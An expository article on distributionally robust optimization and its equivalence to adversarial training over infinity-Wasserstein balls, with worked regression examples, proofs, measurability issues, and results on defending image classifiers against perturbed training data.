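# Distributionally Robust Optimization and Adversarial Training

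## Average loss, worst-case loss and sets of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It fixes a set of plausible distributions and picks the decision whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them. In machine learning, the decision is usually a model's parameters. Adversarial training fits a model, most often a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its inputs do not cause errors. It searches for a damaging change to each example and fits the model to the changed examples. DRO came out of operations research and statistics, and adversarial training came out of work on attacks against image classifiers. Both minimize a worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training minimizes an average loss. They are the same problem when the set of distributions is defined using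 one particular measure of distance between distributions.

### Average loss

A supervised model with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$ and predicts a label $y$. A loss function $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ scores how bad the prediction is; the squared error is a common one. The risk of the model under a distribution $P$ of examples is its expected loss,

$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

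The distribution $P$ that will generate future data is unknown, so the standard approach, empirical risk minimization, chooses the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on $n$ training examples. This is the same as minimizing risk with $P$ replaced by the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training example.

Because $\theta$ is chosen to do best on this sample, its average loss there tends to be lower than its expected loss under the true distribution. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists names that other communities use for it, including "the optimizer's curse" and "optimization bias".

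### Worst-case loss around each example

A low average loss can also hide a model's failures on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. The training sample does not contain these altered inputs, so the average loss over it does not measure how well the model handles them.

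The adversarial risk puts them in. Let an adversary move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, and score the model on the worst result:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big].$$

The label $y$ stays fixed, so the model must predict $y$ for every input in the ball around $x$. The budget applies to each example separately, so the adversary can't carry over what it doesn't use on one image to the next. The norm is usually $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single coordinate, or $\ell_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length. Adversarial risk has no settled definition. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares several definitions and works out when they agree. They differ, for example, in whether the adversary must move each input to a single new point or may choose the point at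 random.

Adversarial training minimizes this quantity on the training set,

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i',y_i).$$

Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max form the standard way to state the problem. Their training method finds a perturbation of each example in the batch that gives a high loss at the current $\theta$, then takes an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, computed at the perturbed inputs. The worst perturbation changes as $\theta$ does, so they use Danskin's theorem to justify this step. The theorem implies that, for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a descent direction for the outer problem.

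The inner maximization is hard to solve exactly for a neural network because the loss is not concave in the input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard when the network uses ReLU activations (units that output the larger of zero and their input). Practitioners therefore search approximately. The fast gradient sign method, which requires the least computation, replaces the loss by its linear approximation at $x$ and takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and whenever a step leaves the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, it moves the point back to the nearest point in the ball. The last point, or the one with the highest loss along the way, serves as the estimate of the worst perturbation.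 Any such search gives a lower bound on the true worst loss, so a model can look robust only because the search was weak.

### Worst-case loss over a set of distributions

DRO moves the worst case up a level, from the single input to the distribution:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal P$, called the ambiguity set, largely determines how DRO behaves. Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between two older approaches, stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution, and DRO reduces to it when $\mathcal P$ has one member. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome in some region. DRO reduces to it when $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution on that region, because the worst of them puts all its mass on the worst point. Treating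 every conceivable outcome alike tends to produce very cautious decisions, and the attraction of DRO is that the modeller can choose an ambiguity set between these two extremes.

The ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ is usually a ball containing every distribution $P$ within some radius of a nominal distribution $\hat P$, normally the empirical distribution of the training examples. A radius of zero gives empirical risk minimization. Some methods use other sets (group DRO, for instance, takes all mixtures of predefined groups of examples), but a ball requires only a notion of distance and a radius.

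Balls around a reference distribution came into use fairly late. In 1958 Herbert Scarf, whom the field commonly credits with the idea of DRO, studied a newsvendor who must order stock before learning the demand and knows only its mean and variance. Scarf asked which order does best against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. For decades afterwards, most work on DRO used sets of this kind, which constrain a few moments and leave the rest of the distribution free. But very different distributions can share their first two moments, so such a set keeps implausible members that plentiful data would rule out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this prompted Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, to use balls around a reference distribution, which the modeller can shrink as data accumulates.

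The phrase "distributional robustness" also has roots in robust statistics, where the statistician Peter Huber used it for methods that withstand outliers, meaning bad points already in the sample. Distributionally robust optimization optimizes against the worst distribution in a set, whereas many estimators from robust statistics optimize against the *best* one.

Two groups working in parallel connected DRO to adversarial examples in 2017. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, showed that the adversary in adversarial training is a special case of one that may perturb the whole training set jointly, and gave an algorithm for training neural networks against this stronger adversary. Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit on the distance with a penalty, which makes the inner search tractable for smooth losses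 when the penalty is large enough, and used this to derive a computable upper bound on the worst-case risk. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat adversarially trained linear regression and the square-root Lasso (a regression method that penalizes large coefficients) as the two ends of a single family of DRO problems.

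### Distances between distributions

Two kinds of distance supply most of the balls. One comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass cheaply. It starts from a ground cost $c(z,\hat z)\ge 0$, the price of moving one unit of probability from the data point $\hat z$ to the data point $z$, with $c(z,z)=0$. The choice of ground cost is where the modeller says which changes to an example are cheap. To forbid changes to labels, Sinha and colleagues set

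$$c\big((x,y),(\hat x,\hat y)\big)=c_x(x,\hat x)+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne\hat y\},$$

so that moving an input has a finite price and altering a label an infinite one. The same device can confine an attack to one region of an image: a change to any pixel outside it costs infinity.

A coupling of $P$ and $\hat P$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(Z,\hat Z)$ in which $Z$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $\hat Z$ on its own has distribution $\hat P$:

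$$\pi(A\times\mathcal Z)=P(A),\qquad \pi(\mathcal Z\times B)=\hat P(B)\quad\text{for all events }A,B.$$

Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions $\hat P$ and $P$ to two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping $\hat P$ into $P$ that specifies how much sand moves from each origin to each destination. The transport cost between the two distributions is the lowest total cost among all such plans.

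The $p$-Wasserstein distance takes the ground cost to be the $p$-th power of a distance $d$ between data points, for some $p\ge1$:

$$W_p(P,\hat P)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

To compute the $p$-Wasserstein distance, we choose the transport plan with the smallest average $p$-th power of the distance moved, then take the $p$-th root to get back to units of distance. With $p=1$, it is the average distance the mass travels under that plan. Larger values of $p$ penalize long moves more heavily.

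Letting $p$ go to infinity leaves the infinity-Wasserstein distance,

$$W_\infty(P,\hat P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(Z,\hat Z)\sim\pi} d(Z,\hat Z),$$

where the essential supremum is the largest distance that occurs once one ignores events of probability zero. Only the longest move counts, and how much mass makes it is irrelevant. Pydi and Jog spell out the consequence: $W_\infty(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$ exactly when some coupling turns one distribution into the other without carrying any mass further than $\varepsilon$. The resemblance to the per-example budget of adversarial training is no accident.

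The other kind of distance ignores geometry. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. When the outcomes are discrete and $\hat P$ gives each of them positive probability, the $f$-divergence of $P$ from $\hat P$ is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{z}\hat P(z)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}\right).$$

The ratio inside is the weight the new distribution gives to an outcome divided by the weight the old one gave it. The function $f$ turns that ratio into a penalty, and the sum averages the penalties using the old weights. Taking $f(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence; $f(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The formula does not depend on the distance between outcomes. For both choices of $f$, the divergence is infinite if $P$ puts any mass on an outcome that had none under $\hat P$.

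### Moving examples and reweighting them

A small example shows how differently these distances behave. A distribution has mass 0.9 at 0 and mass 0.1 at 10, and we change it in one of two ways.

Let the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The cheapest plan carries 0.1 of the mass from 0 to 10 and leaves the rest alone, so the 1-Wasserstein distance is $0.1\times10=1$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is 10, because the extra mass at 10 has nowhere to come from but 0. The chi-square divergence is small:

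$$0.9\left(\tfrac{0.8}{0.9}-1\right)^2+0.1\left(\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}-1\right)^2=0.011+0.1\approx0.11.$$

If we instead keep the weights and shift every point by 0.5, the mass sits at 0.5 and 10.5. Moving each point by 0.5 is the best plan, because no plan can have an average distance smaller than the shift in the mean, which is also 0.5. Every Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.5. The chi-square divergence is infinite because the new points had zero probability before.

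The table adds another column and a third change, which is a nearly invisible shift of the weights. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

| Change | 1-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein | Infinity-Wasserstein | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
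| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.899 and 0.101 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Every point shifts by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite | 1 |

Ambiguity sets differ in whether they limit how far examples can move or how much they can be reweighted. An infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around the original distribution contains the shifted version but excludes any transfer of weight from one point to the other. A chi-square ball of radius 1 contains small transfers of weight but excludes the shifted version. A chi-square ball centred on the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the training examples. A Wasserstein ball with the same centre also contains distributions on inputs outside the sample, which Sinha and colleagues give as a reason to prefer it when the concern is unseen data.

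The two families overlap. A Wasserstein ball with finite $p$ allows some reweighting, and how much depends on how far apart the examples are. Infinite label costs rule out part of this reweighting. If the points 0 and 10 carried different labels, no mass could pass between them, and the change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 would lie at infinite Wasserstein distance for every $p$, though its chi-square divergence would still be 0.11. Total variation belongs to both families. It is the $f$-divergence with $f(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$, and it is also a transport cost with a ground cost of 1 for any move, however short, so it reaches its maximum of 1 in the last row and would do so even for a shift of a millionth.

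### The four-example regression

For comparing formulations it helps to have one model and one dataset small enough to do by hand. Take four examples with a single numerical input, equally weighted:

| Input $x$ | Label $y$ | Prediction $\hat y=x$ | Residual $y-\hat y$ | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The model predicts $\hat y=x$, the residuals are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the average squared loss is 1. The example keeps the model and the labels fixed and examines the model's worst-case risk under each ambiguity set. Training would also search for the model that minimizes that risk. We cannot tell from the table whether the 6 is a genuine label that the model should fit or a typing error.

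An adversary can raise the loss here in two ways, the first of which is to move inputs. The model has slope 1, so moving an input by $t$ in the bad direction adds $t$ to the size of the residual, and an example with residual $r$ then has loss $(|r|+t)^2$. (Stefansson and colleagues give the general formula for linear models, in which a norm of the coefficients multiplies $t$.) A move of 0.5 raises the loss of each of the first three examples from 0 to 0.25. It raises the loss of the fourth, where the model is already wrong, from 4 to 6.25, an increase nine times as large.

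The adversary can instead leave the inputs alone and change the weights. Three of the four losses are zero, so if the fourth example has weight $w$, the risk is $4w$. This is 1 at the original weight of one quarter, 2 if the weight doubles, and 4 if the adversary puts all the weight on that example.

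## Adversarial training as robustness over an infinity-Wasserstein ball

The per-example budget of adversarial training and the radius of an infinity-Wasserstein ball both cap the distance that any one example may travel. A theorem makes the connection exact. For a fixed model $\theta$, the adversarial risk with budget $\varepsilon$ equals the highest risk under any distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution $P$, provided that labels cannot move:

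$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The left side uses a supremum instead of the earlier maximum because some losses do not attain a maximum on the ball. On the right side, changing a label still has infinite transport cost, so each label keeps its share of the data and the adversary can only change the inputs within each label.

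Since the equality holds at every $\theta$, minimizing one side minimizes the other. If $P$ is the empirical distribution of the training set, the left side is the adversarial training objective and the right side is a DRO objective. Staib and Jegelka stated the equality in 2017 with a short informal proof. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, proved it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and Pydi and Jog later extended it to a much wider class of losses.

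### Proof

To see that the worst risk over the ball is at least the adversarial risk, let $T(x,y)$ be a worst perturbation of the example $(x,y)$, meaning a point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ where the loss at label $y$ is highest. Move every example to its worst perturbation and let $Q_T$ be the distribution of the moved examples $(T(x,y),y)$. Pairing each example with its own moved version gives a coupling of $P$ and $Q_T$ in which nothing travels further than $\varepsilon$ and no label changes, so $W_\infty(Q_T,P)\le\varepsilon$. The risk under $Q_T$ is

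$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_T}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;T(x,y),y)\big]=R_\varepsilon(\theta),$$

and the supremum over the ball is at least as large as the value at any one member. If some examples have no worst point, pick a $T_\delta(x,y)$ whose loss falls short of the supremum by at most $\delta$. The same argument shows that the worst risk over the ball is at least $R_\varepsilon(\theta)-\delta$, and $\delta$ can be as small as we like.

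The opposite inequality has to hold for every distribution in the ball, including those that scatter the mass of a single example over several places. Take any $Q$ with $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$ and a coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. Draw a pair $((x,y),(x',y'))$ from $\pi$. With probability one, $y'=y$ and $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so

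$$\ell(\theta;x',y')\ \le\ \sup_{\|x''-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x'',y).$$

We now average both sides over $\pi$. The left side involves only $(x',y')$, which has distribution $Q$, and the right side only $(x,y)$, which has distribution $P$, so the risk under $Q$ is at most the adversarial risk under $P$. Since $Q$ was arbitrary, the theorem follows. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, states this half as a lemma for any Borel function, continuous or not.

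If $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$, then some coupling of $Q$ and $P$ moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. This needs a proof because the infinity-Wasserstein distance is an infimum over couplings, so the bound immediately gives only a sequence of couplings $\pi_n$ that move no mass further than $\varepsilon+1/n$. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove it with a compactness argument. All the $\pi_n$ have the same two marginals, so for any $\delta>0$ a single compact set holds all but $\delta$ of the mass under every $\pi_n$. Prokhorov's theorem then gives a subsequence that converges weakly to some coupling $\pi^*$. For each $m$, the pairs more than $\varepsilon+1/m$ apart form an open set that has probability zero under $\pi_n$ for every $n\ge m$, so it also has probability zero under the weak limit $\pi^*$. This is true for every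 $m$, so $\pi^*$ moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$.

### Measurability

The construction of $Q_T$ assumes that the worst perturbations form a measurable function, since otherwise the moved examples have no well-defined distribution. The expectation on the left side of the theorem also requires a measurable function, and taking a supremum over uncountably many points can destroy measurability. These problems do not arise in adversarial training on a finite dataset, where the expectation is an average of $n$ numbers and any $n$ perturbed points have a well-defined distribution. They arise for the population risk, which is the subject of theorems about generalization and optimal classifiers. Pydi and Jog say that neglecting measurability has led to incorrect proofs in the theoretical literature.

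Khim and Loh's proof illustrates the usual gap, a missing justification for measurability. They note that a worst perturbation exists for each example, since a continuous loss attains its maximum on a closed ball and a loss with finitely many values attains its supremum on any set. They then treat these perturbations together as a random variable. This is correct, but it needs a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees that one can choose a point for each example so that the choices form a measurable function.

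For classification the problem has a geometric form. Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 to the points of a region $A$ and label 0 to everything else. An adversary can make it err on an input $x$ of true label 0 exactly when some point of $A$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, that is, when $x$ belongs to the expansion

$$A^{\oplus\varepsilon}=\bigcup_{a\in A}\{x:\|x-a\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The adversarial error on label 0 is the probability of this set. Probability distributions ordinarily assign probabilities to Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. But Pydi and Jog prove that for every $\varepsilon>0$, some Borel set has an expansion that is not Borel.

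The counterexample is in three dimensions. It starts from a known example of a Borel subset $S$ of the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection onto the first axis is not Borel. Bending the square into a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ around the first axis turns $S$ into a set $A$. Every point of the half-cylinder is at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the axis, and the only point of the axis that close to it is the one with the same first coordinate. So the expansion of $A$ meets the axis in exactly the projection of $S$. If the expansion were Borel, this intersection would be too, so the expansion is not Borel.

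Enlarging the collection of sets that have probabilities solves this problem. The expansion of a Borel set is always an analytic set (a continuous image of a Borel set), and every probability distribution extends uniquely to the analytic sets if every subset of an event of probability zero is also given probability zero. This extension is called the completion, and it makes the adversarial error of every Borel decision region well defined. The same holds for general losses. Frank cites her earlier work with Niles-Weed for the fact that the supremum of any Borel function over $\varepsilon$-balls is measurable for the completion of any Borel measure.

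### Four definitions of adversarial risk

Some theorists avoid the pointwise supremum altogether and describe the adversary directly. Pydi and Jog compare three such descriptions with the pointwise one.

| Definition | What the adversary chooses | Budget constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise supremum, $R_{\sup}$ | the worst input near each example | $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$ |
| Transport maps, $R_{\text{map}}$ | one measurable function $f_y$ for each label $y$ | $\|f_y(x)-x\|\le\varepsilon$ with probability one |
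| Markov kernels, $R_{\text{ker}}$ | for each $x$ and $y$, a probability distribution over new inputs | the new input lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ with probability one |
| Couplings, $R_{W_\infty}$ | for each label, a new distribution of inputs | infinity-Wasserstein distance at most $\varepsilon$ from the old one |

Whenever the pointwise supremum is measurable, the four stand in a fixed order:

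$$R_{\text{map}}\ \le\ R_{\text{ker}}\ \le\ R_{W_\infty}\ \le\ R_{\sup}.$$

A transport map is a kernel that, for each input, puts all its mass on one point. A kernel produces a new distribution of inputs, and pairing old inputs with new ones gives a coupling that stays within the budget. The last inequality follows from the coupling half of the proof above.

Kernels and couplings are always equivalent for inputs in Euclidean space. Pydi and Jog (2019) take a coupling that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$ and split it into the distribution of the old input $x$ and the conditional distribution of the new input given $x$. That conditional distribution is a kernel within budget, and it produces the same new distribution. The argument requires only that the loss itself be measurable, which is why they use the kernel version as their official definition and give the pointwise supremum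 only as an informal one.

Closing the remaining gaps requires conditions on the loss. Pydi and Jog show that the coupling definition matches the pointwise supremum whenever the loss is upper semi-analytic in the input, meaning that for every threshold, the set of inputs with loss above it is analytic. Every Borel-measurable loss qualifies, including the loss of any ordinary neural network.

Their theorem assumes an upper semicontinuous loss, one whose value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. This condition is stronger than the four numbers need to agree, but it guarantees a transport map that attains the worst risk. Without it, the worst risk may not be attained. Take a loss equal to $x$ for $x<1$ and to 0 from 1 onwards, with an example at 0.8 and a budget of 0.2. The adversary can push the loss arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach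 it. The four numbers still coincide for any bounded upper semi-analytic loss, because their proof constructs maps that come within any $\delta>0$ of the supremum.

The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is generally not upper semicontinuous. Pydi and Jog handle it separately for Borel decision regions. Because the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, a map whose loss is within $\tfrac12$ of the supremum attains it, so a worst-case map exists.

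A fifth version, which some papers use to avoid the measurability problem, replaces the expansion $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ with the closed set of all points whose distance to $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This slightly overcounts errors. If $A$ is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, yet no point of $A$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it, so the closed version counts an error that no perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can cause. The extra points have volume zero in Euclidean space, so the discrepancy vanishes when the inputs of each class have a density, but it can matter when the data sit on isolated points, as in a training set.

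All of these definitions hold the original label fixed and penalize any prediction that differs from it. A perfect classifier can therefore have positive adversarial risk, because a perturbation can move an input near the true boundary to a point where another label is correct. Pydi and Jog note that the risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Other definitions count an error only when the prediction differs from the true label of the perturbed input, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

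### The regression with a budget of 0.5

In the four-example regression, moves of 0.5 raise the losses to 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 6.25, so the adversarial risk with that budget is 1.75. The general expression for a model with slope 1 shows where the increase comes from:

$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^4(|r_i|+\varepsilon)^2=\underbrace{1}_{\text{clean risk}}+\underbrace{2\varepsilon\cdot 0.5}_{0.5}+\underbrace{\varepsilon^2}_{0.25}=1.75,$$

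where $0.5$ is the mean absolute residual.

A distribution that attains this value has four equally likely examples. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 move up to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 (moving them down by the same amount gives the same loss), and the input 4 moves down to 3.5, away from its label of 6. Two examples then share the input 3.5, with labels 3 and 6. No other distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss. The labels are all different and cannot move, so any mass with the label 6 must come from the fourth example and lie between 3.5 and 4.5, where the loss is at most 6.25. The same argument bounds the loss for the other three labels. Splitting an example's mass between inputs is allowed but does not increase the expected loss.

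The worst risk over the ball depends on the condition on labels. Suppose the distance between two examples were the larger of the change in input and the change in label, so that both could move by 0.5. The residuals would then grow by 1, and the losses would be 1, 1, 1 and 9. The worst risk over the ball would be 3, while the adversarial risk as usually defined would still be 1.75.

### Which distribution shifts the ball contains

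Adversarial training minimizes the worst risk over the distributions in the ball, so the theorem supports using it against distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on, only when the shifted distribution lies inside the ball. A new camera that brightens every pixel by four of its 255 levels produces a distribution inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, a common budget for small images. A camera mounted at a tilt does not, because turning a photograph by ten degrees changes many of the pixels along its edges by much more than 8/255.

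Changes in the mix of data are a harder case for the inference, because the ball can exclude them however slight they are. The infinity-Wasserstein distance has an equivalent description in terms of sets, which Pydi and Jog use:

$$W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Q(A)\le P(\{z:d(z,A)\le\varepsilon\})\ \text{ for every Borel set }A.$$

A distribution $Q$ lies outside the ball if some region has more probability under $Q$ than the region and its $\varepsilon$-surroundings have under $P$. Suppose 10 percent of the training photographs are night scenes, no night scene lies within $\varepsilon$ of a daytime one, and the share of night scenes in deployment is 10.1 percent. With the night scenes as $A$, the inequality would require 0.101 to be at most 0.1, so the deployment distribution is outside the ball. Similarly, moving a thousandth of the mass in the previous section's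 two-point example gave an infinity-Wasserstein distance of 10. If labels cannot be moved, any change in their proportions gives an infinite distance.

A model can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still do badly when the proportions of the examples change. In the regression, doubling the weight of the fourth example gives a risk of 2, above the bound of 1.75 that the theorem guarantees within the ball. Any weight above 7/16 on that example makes the risk exceed the bound, even if no input changes.

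The same limitation affects the step from a training sample to the population it came from. Staib and Jegelka offer a reason to hope that robustness carries over. If the population lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the sample, then by the triangle inequality every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the population lies within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the sample. A model trained with a budget of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ thus has a guarantee against perturbations of size $\varepsilon_2$ on unseen data. They observe that the population will be within any given distance of a large enough sample. This is true for Wasserstein distances of finite order when labels play no part, but it generally fails for the infinity-Wasserstein distance, because a random sample almost never contains well-separated groups in exactly their true proportions. If half the population is night scenes but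 a sample of 100 contains 49, the population is already as far from the sample as the gap between the night scenes and the rest.

### Training data that someone has perturbed

The theorem is also useful in the opposite direction, when the adversary has already changed the training set. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) study what they call delusive attacks. The attacker slightly changes the training inputs but leaves the labels correct, hoping that a model trained on them will do badly on clean test data. Because the labels are correct, removing mislabelled examples does not defend against the attack.

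Let $D$ be the clean distribution and $\hat D$ the perturbed one, with $W_\infty(\hat D,D)\le\varepsilon$, and write $R_{\varepsilon,\hat D}$ for the adversarial risk under $\hat D$. Distance is symmetric, so the clean distribution lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the perturbed one. Hence, for every model,

$$R_D(\theta)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(Q,\hat D)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(\theta)\ =\ R_{\varepsilon,\hat D}(\theta).$$

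The inequality holds because $D$ is one of the candidates for $Q$, and the equality follows from the theorem. Adversarial training on the perturbed data therefore minimizes an upper bound on the clean risk. If an attacker with budget 0.5 had produced the four regression examples, the model's risk on the originals would be at most 1.75.

An upper bound is useful only if it is reasonably low, and an attacker might try to make it high. The triangle inequality limits how far this can go. Moving the perturbed data by another $\varepsilon$ takes them at most $2\varepsilon$ from the clean data, so $R_{\varepsilon,\hat D}(\theta)\le R_{2\varepsilon,D}(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. If $\hat\theta$ minimizes the adversarial risk on the perturbed distribution exactly, then

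$$R_D(\hat\theta)\ \le\ R_{\varepsilon,\hat D}(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta R_{2\varepsilon,D}(\theta).$$

So whatever the attacker does, the defended model's clean risk is at most the lowest adversarial risk achievable on clean data with twice the budget. Tao and colleagues point out that the bound still holds, but is looser, if the defender overestimates the attacker's budget, and that the guarantee is lost if the defender underestimates it.

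They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with six attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, and its last two columns show the lowest and highest accuracy across the six attacks.

| Training method | Clean training data | Most damaging attack | Least damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
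| Standard training | 94.62% | 9.40% | 61.35% |
| Training with random noise | 94.26% | 10.52% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% |

Standard training fell to chance accuracy under the worst attacks. One of them added the same random pattern to every image of a class, so the network learned the patterns and ignored the objects, and standard training reached only 10.12 percent accuracy. Adversarial training recovered almost all the accuracy it could achieve on clean data. Random noise within the same ball recovered very little, so the gain came from the search for the worst perturbation. On clean data, adversarial training loses nine points of accuracy compared with standard training.

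The guarantee doesn't account for all of this success. In experiments where the attacker had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the defender did best with budgets of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack, and the theorem gives no guarantee at those budgets. The attacks were heuristics that used little of a worst-case attacker's power, and most were built against a network with standard training. An attacker who anticipated the defence might do better, within the limit set by the doubled budget. Tao and colleagues also warn that adversarial training may widen the gap in accuracy between groups, in which case a change in the mix of groups would do more harm to accuracy.

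In another experiment, whether adversarial training worked depended on the choice of distance. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset places a handwritten digit above a photograph, and either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. Standard networks rely on the digit alone. Earlier attempts at adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 over the whole image had brought no improvement. Tao and colleagues let the adversary change the digit by up to 1 per pixel, enough to turn any digit into any other, and assigned an infinite distance to any change in the photograph. A VGG-16 network trained this way scored 91.3 percent on the ordinary test images and 91.2 percent after the digits were randomized, while the standard network scored 99.9 and 49.1 percent. Randomizing the digits is a large shift by most measures, but it moves each example by at most 1 in the chosen distance,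 so the shifted distribution lies inside the ball.

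## Moving pixels within an image and moving examples within a dataset

An infinity-Wasserstein ball requires a distance between examples, which in the previous section was usually a norm of the change in the input. Some researchers instead use another Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one image is from another. "Wasserstein" therefore has two meanings in work on adversarial examples. The distribution can be a single image, in which the adversary moves brightness from pixel to pixel, or the dataset, in which the adversary moves whole examples. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) introduced the pixel version as an attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* and contrasted it with the work of Sinha and colleagues, who perturb the distribution of the data. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Certifying Model Accuracy under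 Distribution Shifts*, but their guarantees concern the distance between the distributions from which images come.

### The distance between two images

Write an image as a list $x$ of $n$ pixel values, scaled to sum to 1, and let $C_{ij}$ be the distance from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The pixel-transport distance is

$$d_{\mathcal W}(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j,$$

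where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the brightness that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance from the first section, with pixels in place of data points.

Take a row of four pixels with all its brightness on the first, $(1,0,0,0)$.

| Change | New row | Pixel transport | Max norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything by one pixel | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
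| Move 10% by one pixel | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Move everything by three pixels | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Spread it evenly | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Dim the row by 10% | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | not allowed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

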